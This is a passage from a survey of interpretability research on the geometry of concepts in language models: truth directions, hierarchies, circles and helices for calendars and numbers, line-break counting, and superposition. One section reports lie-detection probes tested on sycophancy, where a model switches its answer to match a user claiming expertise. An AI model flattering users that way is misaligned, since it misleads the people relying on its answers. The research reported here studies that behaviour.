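The other paper, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), tested whether LLaMA-2 models have a direction for truth. It used simple true or false statements about facts the models had probably learned, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and versions containing "not".

Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to choose which activations to study. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabelled statement about Chicago. They then copied in activations from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Some of the activations that moved the answer towards TRUE were in the middle layers at the end of the statement, including its closing punctuation. In the two larger models, activations at this position formed visibly separate groups for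 true and false statements.

True and false statements did not always separate along the same axis. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis for "larger than" statements pointed the opposite way from the axis for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model the two agreed. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models rely more on properties that go with truth only in some sentences. For example, "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but both mention a city and country that are closely associated. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" may learn to detect this association instead of truth. Training on both kinds of sentence makes association useless as a clue, and it improved accuracy on other topics.

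The strongest evidence came from testing probes on topics they weren't trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting plausible text rather than truth. For negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89, because the most likely ending usually makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones in datasets like this.

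Adding a truth direction to a false statement's activations made the model more likely to label it TRUE. Marks and Tegmark scored this effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, while the logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33. The two directions were about equally accurate as probes, so their accuracy did not predict which would change the output more.

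This steering test is weaker evidence about truth than the transfers are. It used only affirmative statements about Spanish words, for which truth and probability were strongly correlated (0.95). A direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 in the same model, although it was a poor truth probe. Uncontroversial statements also can't be used to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

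### One truth direction or many?

Later work has made a single truth direction less plausible. Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that affirmative and negated statements share a representation of truth that occupies several dimensions, as Vicidomini recounts in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found that truth directions vary greatly between layers and emerge in later layers for reasoning tasks than for factual ones. Even a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changed the geometry and how well the probes generalised. When a probe fails at one layer or with one prompt, a probe at another layer or with another prompt may therefore still succeed.

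Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statements: true by definition, empirical, logical, true within a work of fiction, and ethical. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the others.

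The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the sycophancy test, the model answered a science question and sometimes switched to the answer favoured by a user who claimed expertise. Ying and colleagues count a switch as a lie, though the model may have treated the user's expertise as evidence. In the other test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements and true ones counted as lies. This reverses the usual labels, so a probe that measured only factual truth would have scored near 0. A score near 0.5 suggests that the direction no longer separated true from false statements.

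A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain may find a mixture of the two. However, the probe trained on all the datasets may have succeeded by adding up several narrow directions, just as a latitude probe could add up directions for individual countries. Their steering results do not rule this out. Steering along the specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made its performance slightly worse. There is therefore little sign that the model uses the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

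Their work also offers another lesson about cosine. The ordinary cosine between two probes' directions explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary explained 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀ Σ b / √(aᵀ Σ a × bᵀ Σ b)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The improvement makes sense because those activations vary along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, and differences between probes in the other dimensions hardly affect their readings. But this quantity is also exactly the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, another probe whose readings correlate with it must do well too, so the near-perfect fit is partly a result of how the measure is defined.

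Training a model to act as an assistant seems to change its geometry. Probes trained on factual and other ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. So a truth direction found in one version of a model may detect lies less well in the next.

### Categories and the problem of high dimensions

Many concepts, unlike truth, have no natural opposite. For example, no word means the same as "dog" except that it isn't an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) extended the formal account to such concepts. The paper represents "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. It represents a set of alternatives as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one category at each corner, so mammal, bird, fish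 and reptile form a tetrahedron.

Their theory also predicts how hierarchies of concepts are represented. Steering towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals, so the step from "animal" to "bird" should be at a right angle to the vector for "animal". For example, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "bird" could be (2, 1, 0), since the difference, (0, 1, 0), is perpendicular to (2, 0, 0). Choe and colleagues reported finding these patterns in Gemma and LLaMA-3 using the causal inner product.

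Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the patterns would appear even if the model had learned nothing about animals. They put random words into meaningless categories, and the categories formed the same shapes. They also replaced the trained unembedding matrix with random numbers and found the same geometry after whitening.

Tetrahedra and near-right angles are common in high-dimensional space. Any four points that do not share a plane form a tetrahedron, and in thousands of dimensions, four points almost never share one. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2 7B's activations, are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 above or below zero. Whitening also pushes real word vectors towards right angles, because it removes correlations that would otherwise concentrate them in some directions.

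In a small replication, a commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the objection on the forum LessWrong, found that random words from Gemma's vocabulary also formed simplices, the family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra. But the corners of these simplices lay closer to the centre than those of the animal categories, so the size of the shape may carry information that its form does not.

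Golechha and colleagues also apply their objection to the earlier paper on counterfactual pairs, but it affects some of that paper's findings more than others. The near-right angles between separable concepts are weak evidence, because random directions are also nearly perpendicular. The finding that a word pair left out of the average still aligned with it is stronger evidence, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost never point the same way, and random word pairs did not align with the average.

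Hierarchies can have a regular geometry without exact right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses how often words appear near one another to predict that the directions of greatest variation should separate broad categories first and finer ones later. Both word2vec's static word vectors (2013) and large language models showed this order. This prediction is more demanding than perpendicularity because it specifies which categories should separate and in what order.

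### Hierarchies inside the model

The work on polytopes covered only the unembedding matrix and concepts that fit in a single token. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the middle layers and longer names, such as "Babe Ruth". For the prompt "Osaka is part of", they approximated the model's computation with a linear map from the activation at "Osaka" to a later representation of "Japan". They then ran the map backwards from "Japan" to get a direction that should be present in the activation of any place in Japan.

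This allowed the researchers to fit the map for places on examples from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test it on Asia and Africa, so the direction for "part of Japan" came from a map fitted without any Asian examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the parent whose direction best matched the activation gave the right answer for 68% of places, 93% of organisations and 52% of research topics. Averaging the activations of each parent's members gave 41%, 35% and 29%.

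The directions also affected the output. When Sakata and colleagues subtracted the direction for one parent and added that for another at every layer, the model favored the new parent in 67% of cases for places and 35% for research topics. The change made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan and classify Hank Aaron, a baseball player, as a soccer player, but it still classified LeBron James as a basketball player.

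The method worked best with a map restricted to about 150 to 250 dimensions, compared with 3,000 to 5,000 in the models' activations. Maps trained on one domain, such as places, were still fairly accurate in another, such as people, but interventions based on them succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. So a probe that transfers well between domains may not have found a direction that works for interventions in both.

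In Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, directions were also more reliable for reading a concept than for changing the model's predictions. On a set of examples shared by all the models tested, reading accuracy for organisms was 80%, but interventions succeeded only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations this model uses for its predictions may not be linear. Later layers may also have compensated for the interventions, or the method may have found the wrong directions.

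Their most general claim is that hierarchies in different domains have similar shapes despite lying in different subspaces. A measure of how clusters and holes form in clouds of points gave distances of roughly 0.3 to 2.5 between hierarchical domains, compared with about 4.3 between these domains and nouns from ordinary text. The comparison is flawed because the points for the hierarchies were directions produced by the backwards map, while the points for the nouns were plain activations. Some of the similarity may come from the map, so meaningless hierarchies put through the same map would have been a better baseline.

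### Concepts as lattices

A tree gives each concept one parent, but real concepts overlap. A penguin is both a bird and a swimmer. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that directions can represent such overlaps if each one comes with a threshold. An attribute such as "can fly" then divides the space in two, and activations on one side of the boundary have the attribute:

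v · d ≥ τ

Here v is the activation, d is the attribute's direction and τ is its threshold. A concept is the region where several attributes hold at once. The meet of two concepts is the region where the attributes of both hold, and their join is the narrowest concept that includes both. A collection of concepts is a lattice if every pair has a meet and a join.

Xiong proves that thresholded directions always generate a lattice. We learn little about language models from this, because the proof uses a standard result that applies to any table of objects and attributes, including a random one. The hypothesis depends on whether the attributes in the activations match real ones, and whether the order of the concepts in the lattice matches their real order.

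To test this, Xiong took words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of relations between words. GPT-4o supplied the attributes and labeled which words had them. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, directions and thresholds recovered the attributes with F1 scores of 70% to 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. Because the labels came from GPT-4o, the scores measure agreement with its output as much as with the facts.

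Xiong also used the attributes to predict which concepts include which others, and compared the predictions with WordNet's hierarchy. The F1 scores ranged from 57% to 77%, and were higher than those of a method based on average activations in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain. This is better evidence because people built the hierarchy, but the predictions still contain many errors.

The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. The join of "dog" and "wolf" gave sensible generalisations such as "predator" and "canine". Their meet, which should contain only things that are both, gave "dog", "hound" and "puppy", and the meet of "horse" and "zebra" gave "horse", "pony" and "stallion". Both lists look like neighbours of the first word. This may be partly because the formula takes the smaller of the two concepts' values for each attribute, whereas something that belongs to both concepts should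 have the attributes of both.

### What directions predict, and where the tests are weak

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found that the directions for related concepts are far from perpendicular. If every concept had its own perpendicular direction, steering one would leave the others unchanged. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each of 32 scales, they built a direction in two Llama models by averaging the differences within ten pairs of antonyms. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

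Scales that people used in similar ways had directions with a high cosine similarity, meaning the angle between them was small. In the smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, three dimensions captured more than 45% of the variation among the 32 directions, compared with about 9% if the directions had all been at right angles to each other. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call it "soft". Such side effects were larger when the two directions had a higher cosine similarity. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both the intended effects and the side effects were much smaller.

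This result supports the idea that concepts are stored as directions, but it conflicts with the idea that separable concepts should be at right angles. Beauty and softness can vary independently, since a diamond is both beautiful and hard. The antonym pairs may be the cause, because "beautiful" is also a word of praise, and the average difference may include a general direction for good and bad. The later layers may also infer softness from beauty, as people do. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because it changed the word's activation and measured only the model's final answer.

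The strongest evidence that concepts are stored as directions comes from successful predictions about new cases, such as how an unseen word pair would differ, which direction places on an untested continent would share, or which side effects steering would have. Perpendicular directions are much weaker evidence on their own, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular too. A linear probe that fits existing labels is also much weaker evidence on its own, because a probe with thousands of weights can often fit them by combining many simpler features. Tests on new categories, with meaningless concepts as a baseline, would guard against both problems.

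The account also does not predict which concepts will lack a direction. Thing⇒part pairs did not share one, perhaps because a bus differs from its seats in other ways than a tree differs from its leaves. But the same could be said of countries and their capitals, which did share a direction.

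## Which concepts need more than one direction?

The days of the week don't fit on a line, because they repeat. If Monday were at one end and Sunday at the other, two neighbouring days would be as far apart as possible. A circle keeps all neighbours close, but it needs two dimensions. Researchers have found circles and more complicated curves in language models for calendar concepts, numbers and positions in a line of text. As with single directions, it is harder to find out whether the models use these shapes.

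### Weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one direction, without choosing the concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Two directions are enough to describe any point on a circle, but most points need both. Training penalises each active direction, so the autoencoder tends to learn many directions around the circle instead. Neighbouring directions have a high cosine similarity, so Engels and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the right order in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in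 GPT-2.

A plane can also hold two separate concepts, such as latitude and longitude, which researchers can treat as two features if they vary independently. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle passes this test because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values. When the team scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 for irreducibility, the three calendar groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

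To see what a circle offers, number the days from Monday = 0 and place day n at

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

Each day is then 360/7, or about 51, degrees from the next. Saturday, day 5, is at 5 × 360/7 ≈ 257 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). Two more steps add about 103 degrees and complete the circle at Monday. Wednesday, at 103 degrees, has coordinates (−0.22, 0.97), so the horizontal direction alone cannot distinguish it from Saturday. Some other directions in the plane would separate all seven days, but none would put them in calendar order.

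Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether the models use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, although it has the circles too. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the starting day to another day's point on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

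These interventions show that the models can read the starting day from the circle. The team changed an input to the sum and observed only the answer, so the results don't establish whether the models add by moving around the circle.

### Numbers on a helix

Small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, can add by combining angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that language models do something similar in ordinary addition. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the activations for numbers varied partly along a line and partly in cycles. Their formula combines the two:

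helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The four periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix that converts the nine numbers in brackets into an activation. With one period, the formula would describe an ordinary helix, shaped like a coiled spring, but with four it describes four circles that share one line.

The model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, a method Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm. For example, to add 27 and 35 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, the model adds 252 degrees (7 × 36) and 180 degrees (5 × 36). The sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 62. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and 97.2 + 126 gives 223.2 degrees, the position of 62. This circle has a different position for each number from 0 to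 99, but neighbours are close together and are easier to distinguish on the circles with shorter periods.

Researchers tested a formula that places numbers on a helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the activation at that number with the right number's point on the helix. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they used the right number's whole activation. Nine directions chosen to capture the most variation raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. But the helix did worse than the nine directions for multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), so it probably misses some of the structure in the model's representation of numbers.

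Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the helices through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices from the two numbers to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an output. But the researchers could not isolate the step that adds the angles, which is the core of the proposed algorithm.

### Adding six months to August

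Calendar questions require the same kind of arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents months on a circle at the word "August". If it found the answer by moving around this circle, the circle should also appear at the end of the prompt, where the model combines the month with the six. Information about the answer appears there right after the MLP in layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25.

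The model appears to represent the ordinary number 14 before it answers that six months after August is February, since August is month 8. Patching, or copying, the part of the activation that holds the answer from the August question into a plain addition prompt made the model output 14 or 114. Across all the month questions, such patches produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made a month more likely. Patching from "6+8=" into a month question produced February. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, patching still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases, which suggests that the model often fails when it converts the sum back into a month.

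Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, do most of that layer's addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the outputs add up to a vector that points to the right position on a circle with the same period. This evidence for addition with circles is more detailed than Kantamneni and Tegmark's, but the circles represent decimal numbers, not months. The step from Saturday to Monday therefore illustrates how the weekdays are laid out, but not how this model computes the answer. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

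### Helix, digit circles or line?

Other researchers have described models' representations of numbers more simply. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Levy and Geva used circles for decimal digits, while Zhu and colleagues used a line. The helix contains both a line and a circle with period 10, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to. A probe for only one of them can succeed while the other is also present.

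In their arithmetic study, Kumar and colleagues compared six candidate shapes for number representations, including a line, a circle and a simple helix, with a cubic polynomial as the baseline. They scored each shape on how well it fit the data and penalised flexibility that the data didn't require. A ribbon or a torus won all 338 comparisons that had a clear winner. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the number, and a torus combines two circles with different periods. Across all 1,457 fits, a circle scored highest four times, a simple helix twice and a line never.

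This is evidence against the simplest accounts, but it isn't conclusive. The helix in the comparison had a single period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's had four. Kumar and colleagues also measured activations only at the equals sign, where the model is already preparing its answer. They suggest that this preparation may explain why the ribbon did better than the circle. The best shape also doesn't account for everything the model uses. Ablating the shape's directions (at most five) lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, which is 61% of the effect of ablating every direction the probe found. None of the 217 shapes for carries and digits of the answer passed the ownership test, so related quantities may have produced them.

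### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A representation manifold is a curve or surface in activation space whose points represent the values of a concept. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* describes it with a function that assigns each value its own point. If the function is continuous, so that small changes in the value move the point only slightly, the points form a manifold. A range of dates gives a curve, a cycle gives a loop, and a rectangular map gives a sheet. A curve is one-dimensional because one number specifies a position on it, but it can bend through many dimensions of activation space.

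The days of the week give only seven points, so researchers have to interpolate the rest of the loop. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the model uses the points in between. They fitted a smooth loop through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B, then moved the activation around it in equal steps at an early layer. The later activations and the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had reported smooth changes in a similar experiment, but they had steered close to the output, where few layers remain that could turn a gradual change into a sudden one.

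Gupta and colleagues tested whether the points between two days represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts for clock times, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. When the team steered "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day in a sentence about a train, the model's predicted departure time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in another direction, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

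Points on the circle between two days don't seem to represent uncertainty about the day either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed close to the angle of one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the circle. When both days were presented as equally likely, activations were 21% to 27% nearer the centre than for sentences that left no doubt about the day.

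The weekdays look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than a continuous loop. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that activations from ordinary text lie where small changes have little effect, which Gupta and colleagues say needs more study. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not apply to quantities that vary continuously or take many values.

### How a model decides to break a line

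A character count needs more than one direction, because it has many values and the differences between nearby values matter. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width. The model receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts. In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to output a newline first. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit, since it would bring the line to 46 with the space.

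The count begins with the embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. In the first layer, several attention heads attend to the previous newline when they are near the start of a line, and to recent tokens further along. A head's attention to the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far. The head's output reflects this token count multiplied by an average of about four characters per token, with a correction for long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the outputs of several heads add up to a curve. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more precise.

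Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions. A linear regression still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a linear probe alone would have suggested that one direction was enough. At each newline, the activation similarly encodes the line's width, the number of characters since the previous newline, on a curve.

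Other attention heads then compare the two, using a dot product between the current position and the earlier newline. If the count and the width each lay along one direction, the dot product would multiply them and would simply grow as either got larger. On a circle, the dot product depends on the difference between the angles:

(cos θ, sin θ) · (cos φ, sin φ) = cos(θ − φ)

The dot product of two points on a circle is largest when their angles are equal. The same principle applies to the more complicated curves that represent the number of characters in the current line and the line width. An attention head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the match is best when the count is slightly below the width, near the end of the line. The cosine similarity between the count and width directions is at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but reaches almost 1 after the head's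 transformation. Several heads with different rotations can together distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head cannot do alone.

Finally, the model has to check whether the next word fits on the line. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. In the example, "aluminum" doesn't fit because it needs 9 characters, including the space before it, and only 8 remain. A boundary based on average activations identified line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

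The interventions support this account. Replacing the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count changed the model's prediction of a newline, even when the researchers changed the activation only along the curve's six directions. Ablating those directions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the account to construct a misleading input. In records of changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark a place where a count might restart, and some heads that normally attend to the previous newline attend to "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the line's length, disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only moderate effects, and the few with strong effects came mainly from code or were separators.

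Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model computes a line width when earlier lines have different lengths, or how it handles words made of several tokens. They had first tried probing and patching but made little progress, partly because they were looking for a combination of position and width that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, adding a fixed direction to an activation can move it off the curve. For example, the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside the circle. On a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.71 from the centre. An activation inside the circle may not correspond to any value of the concept.

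Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested this with an estimate that a model makes from its prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the team varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread (standard deviation) at 100, the activations formed a curve. Varying the spread at a fixed mean gave a second curve, perpendicular to the first.

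They then tried to shift the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. Going halfway along the straight line from the average activation for 300 to the one for 700 moved the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Following the curve moved the mean while keeping the spread much closer to 100. Steering along one fixed probe direction also changed the spread, while following a series of probes with changing directions preserved it, but only between 300 and 500.

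The model's predicted distribution can also widen without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through the list, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So the activations also left the curve for a constant spread when the model changed its estimate on its own. Steering in a straight line changes more than the researchers intended, but it may do so by adding uncertainty, not just by pushing the activation somewhere meaningless.

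### Finding curves mixed with other information

Sarfati and colleagues could generate as many clean examples as they needed. In ordinary text, an activation also carries much that has nothing to do with the concept. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* assumes that the two parts add up:

x = φ(z) + η

Here x is the activation, φ(z) is the point on the manifold for the concept's value z, and η is everything else. The method, called the Manifold Probe, looks for φ. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year a song came out. The Manifold Probe learns its targets as well, by searching for smooth functions of the year that it can predict linearly from the activations. Each new function has to be uncorrelated with those already found, so that it adds something. On a clean circle of weekdays, for example, the method would find a cosine and a sine. It then estimates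 a direction u for each function f, along which the activations change as f changes, and adds up the results:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

The paper applied the method to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Some of the functions it found were easier to predict than the dates or coordinates. Suitable combinations of these functions roughly separated the decades, and separated many of the states. Steering along the curve for dates changed the years the model gave for famous works, so the curve probably helps determine its answers.

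This method needs labelled examples, unlike the search that found the weekday circles. It also assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates don't satisfy this assumption well, since older works also differ from newer ones in their creators and subjects. Part of the curve could therefore represent other things that changed over time, rather than the date itself.

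### Which item fills which role

Some content needs more than one direction because its parts have an order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so adding up one vector per word would give both sentences the same representation. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. Each role, such as biter or bitten, has a vector, and so does each filler, such as "dog" or "man". Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The representation of the whole sentence is the sum of the results for all its role-filler pairs.

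Suppose that "dog" is (1, 2), "man" is (3, 1), the biter role is (1, 0) and the bitten role is (0, 1). Binding gives a small table of numbers for each sentence, with one column per role:

| | Dog bites man: biter | Dog bites man: bitten | Man bites dog: biter | Man bites dog: bitten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Second entry | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two sentences now have different representations. Multiplying a sentence's table by the biter role, (1, 0), recovers the biter. For the first sentence, this gives (1, 2), the vector for "dog". The same operation recovers each filler exactly whenever the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, even if they don't line up with the table's columns.

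In the calendar questions, the roles are the starting month and the number of months to add. In "six months after October", their fillers are October and six. Feucht and colleagues found a separate subspace for each role at the end of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18. Copying only the starting month from this question into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, two months after October. Patches of this kind produced the expected answer in more than 95% of cases, so the model represents the two roles separately. However, the researchers trained a separate map for each role, so the result doesn't show that the model binds fillers to roles by a general rule such as Smolensky's.

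### Do curves refute the linear representation hypothesis?

Circular representations refute a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two claims: that every feature lies along a single line, and that an activation is a sum of a few such features. The circles are evidence against the first claim but compatible with the second. Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are still linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions.

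On this broader view, a feature can have several dimensions as long as it can be scaled and added to others. Scaling a weekday's point on the circle makes the day more or less prominent without turning it into another day. Gurnee and colleagues likewise allow a whole curve to shrink towards the origin. The activation at "Monday" in a news report would then be Monday's point plus vectors for the rest of the context.

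The weekday experiments offer some support for both properties. Uncertainty about the day moved activations towards the centre of the circle while mostly preserving their angle, much as scaling would. Gupta and colleagues also took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the others. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations by the same vector. Subtracting this shift reduced the scatter among activations for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, as expected if the effects of day and context roughly add.

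The broader hypothesis is also harder to refute. Any seven points fit in a flat subspace of six dimensions, so finding that the weekdays lie in a subspace means little unless it has few dimensions. Whether features add up is a more demanding test, and Sarfati and colleagues report a case that fails it. Adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread did not reproduce the activations for other combinations of mean and spread. The test is informative only if researchers decide which concepts are separate before they look at the activations. Otherwise, they could treat mean and spread as a single two-dimensional feature and do the same with any other concepts that fail to add up, so no result could count against the hypothesis.

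## How can a model hold more concepts than it has dimensions?

If an activation is a sum of features, later layers have to separate those features. This is easy when the features lie at right angles, but a space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream and about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so there aren't enough perpendicular directions even for its tokens, let alone for all the people, places and rules of grammar it has learned about.

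In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes errors, which stay small if few enough features are active at once.

### Three features in a plane

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

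h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the compressed list, and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features to which the researchers had assigned more importance.

The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Let the directions be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and let b be zero. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5.

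| Active features | Compressed list h | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference and the reconstruction is perfect. When two are active, the network reconstructs both at half their strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

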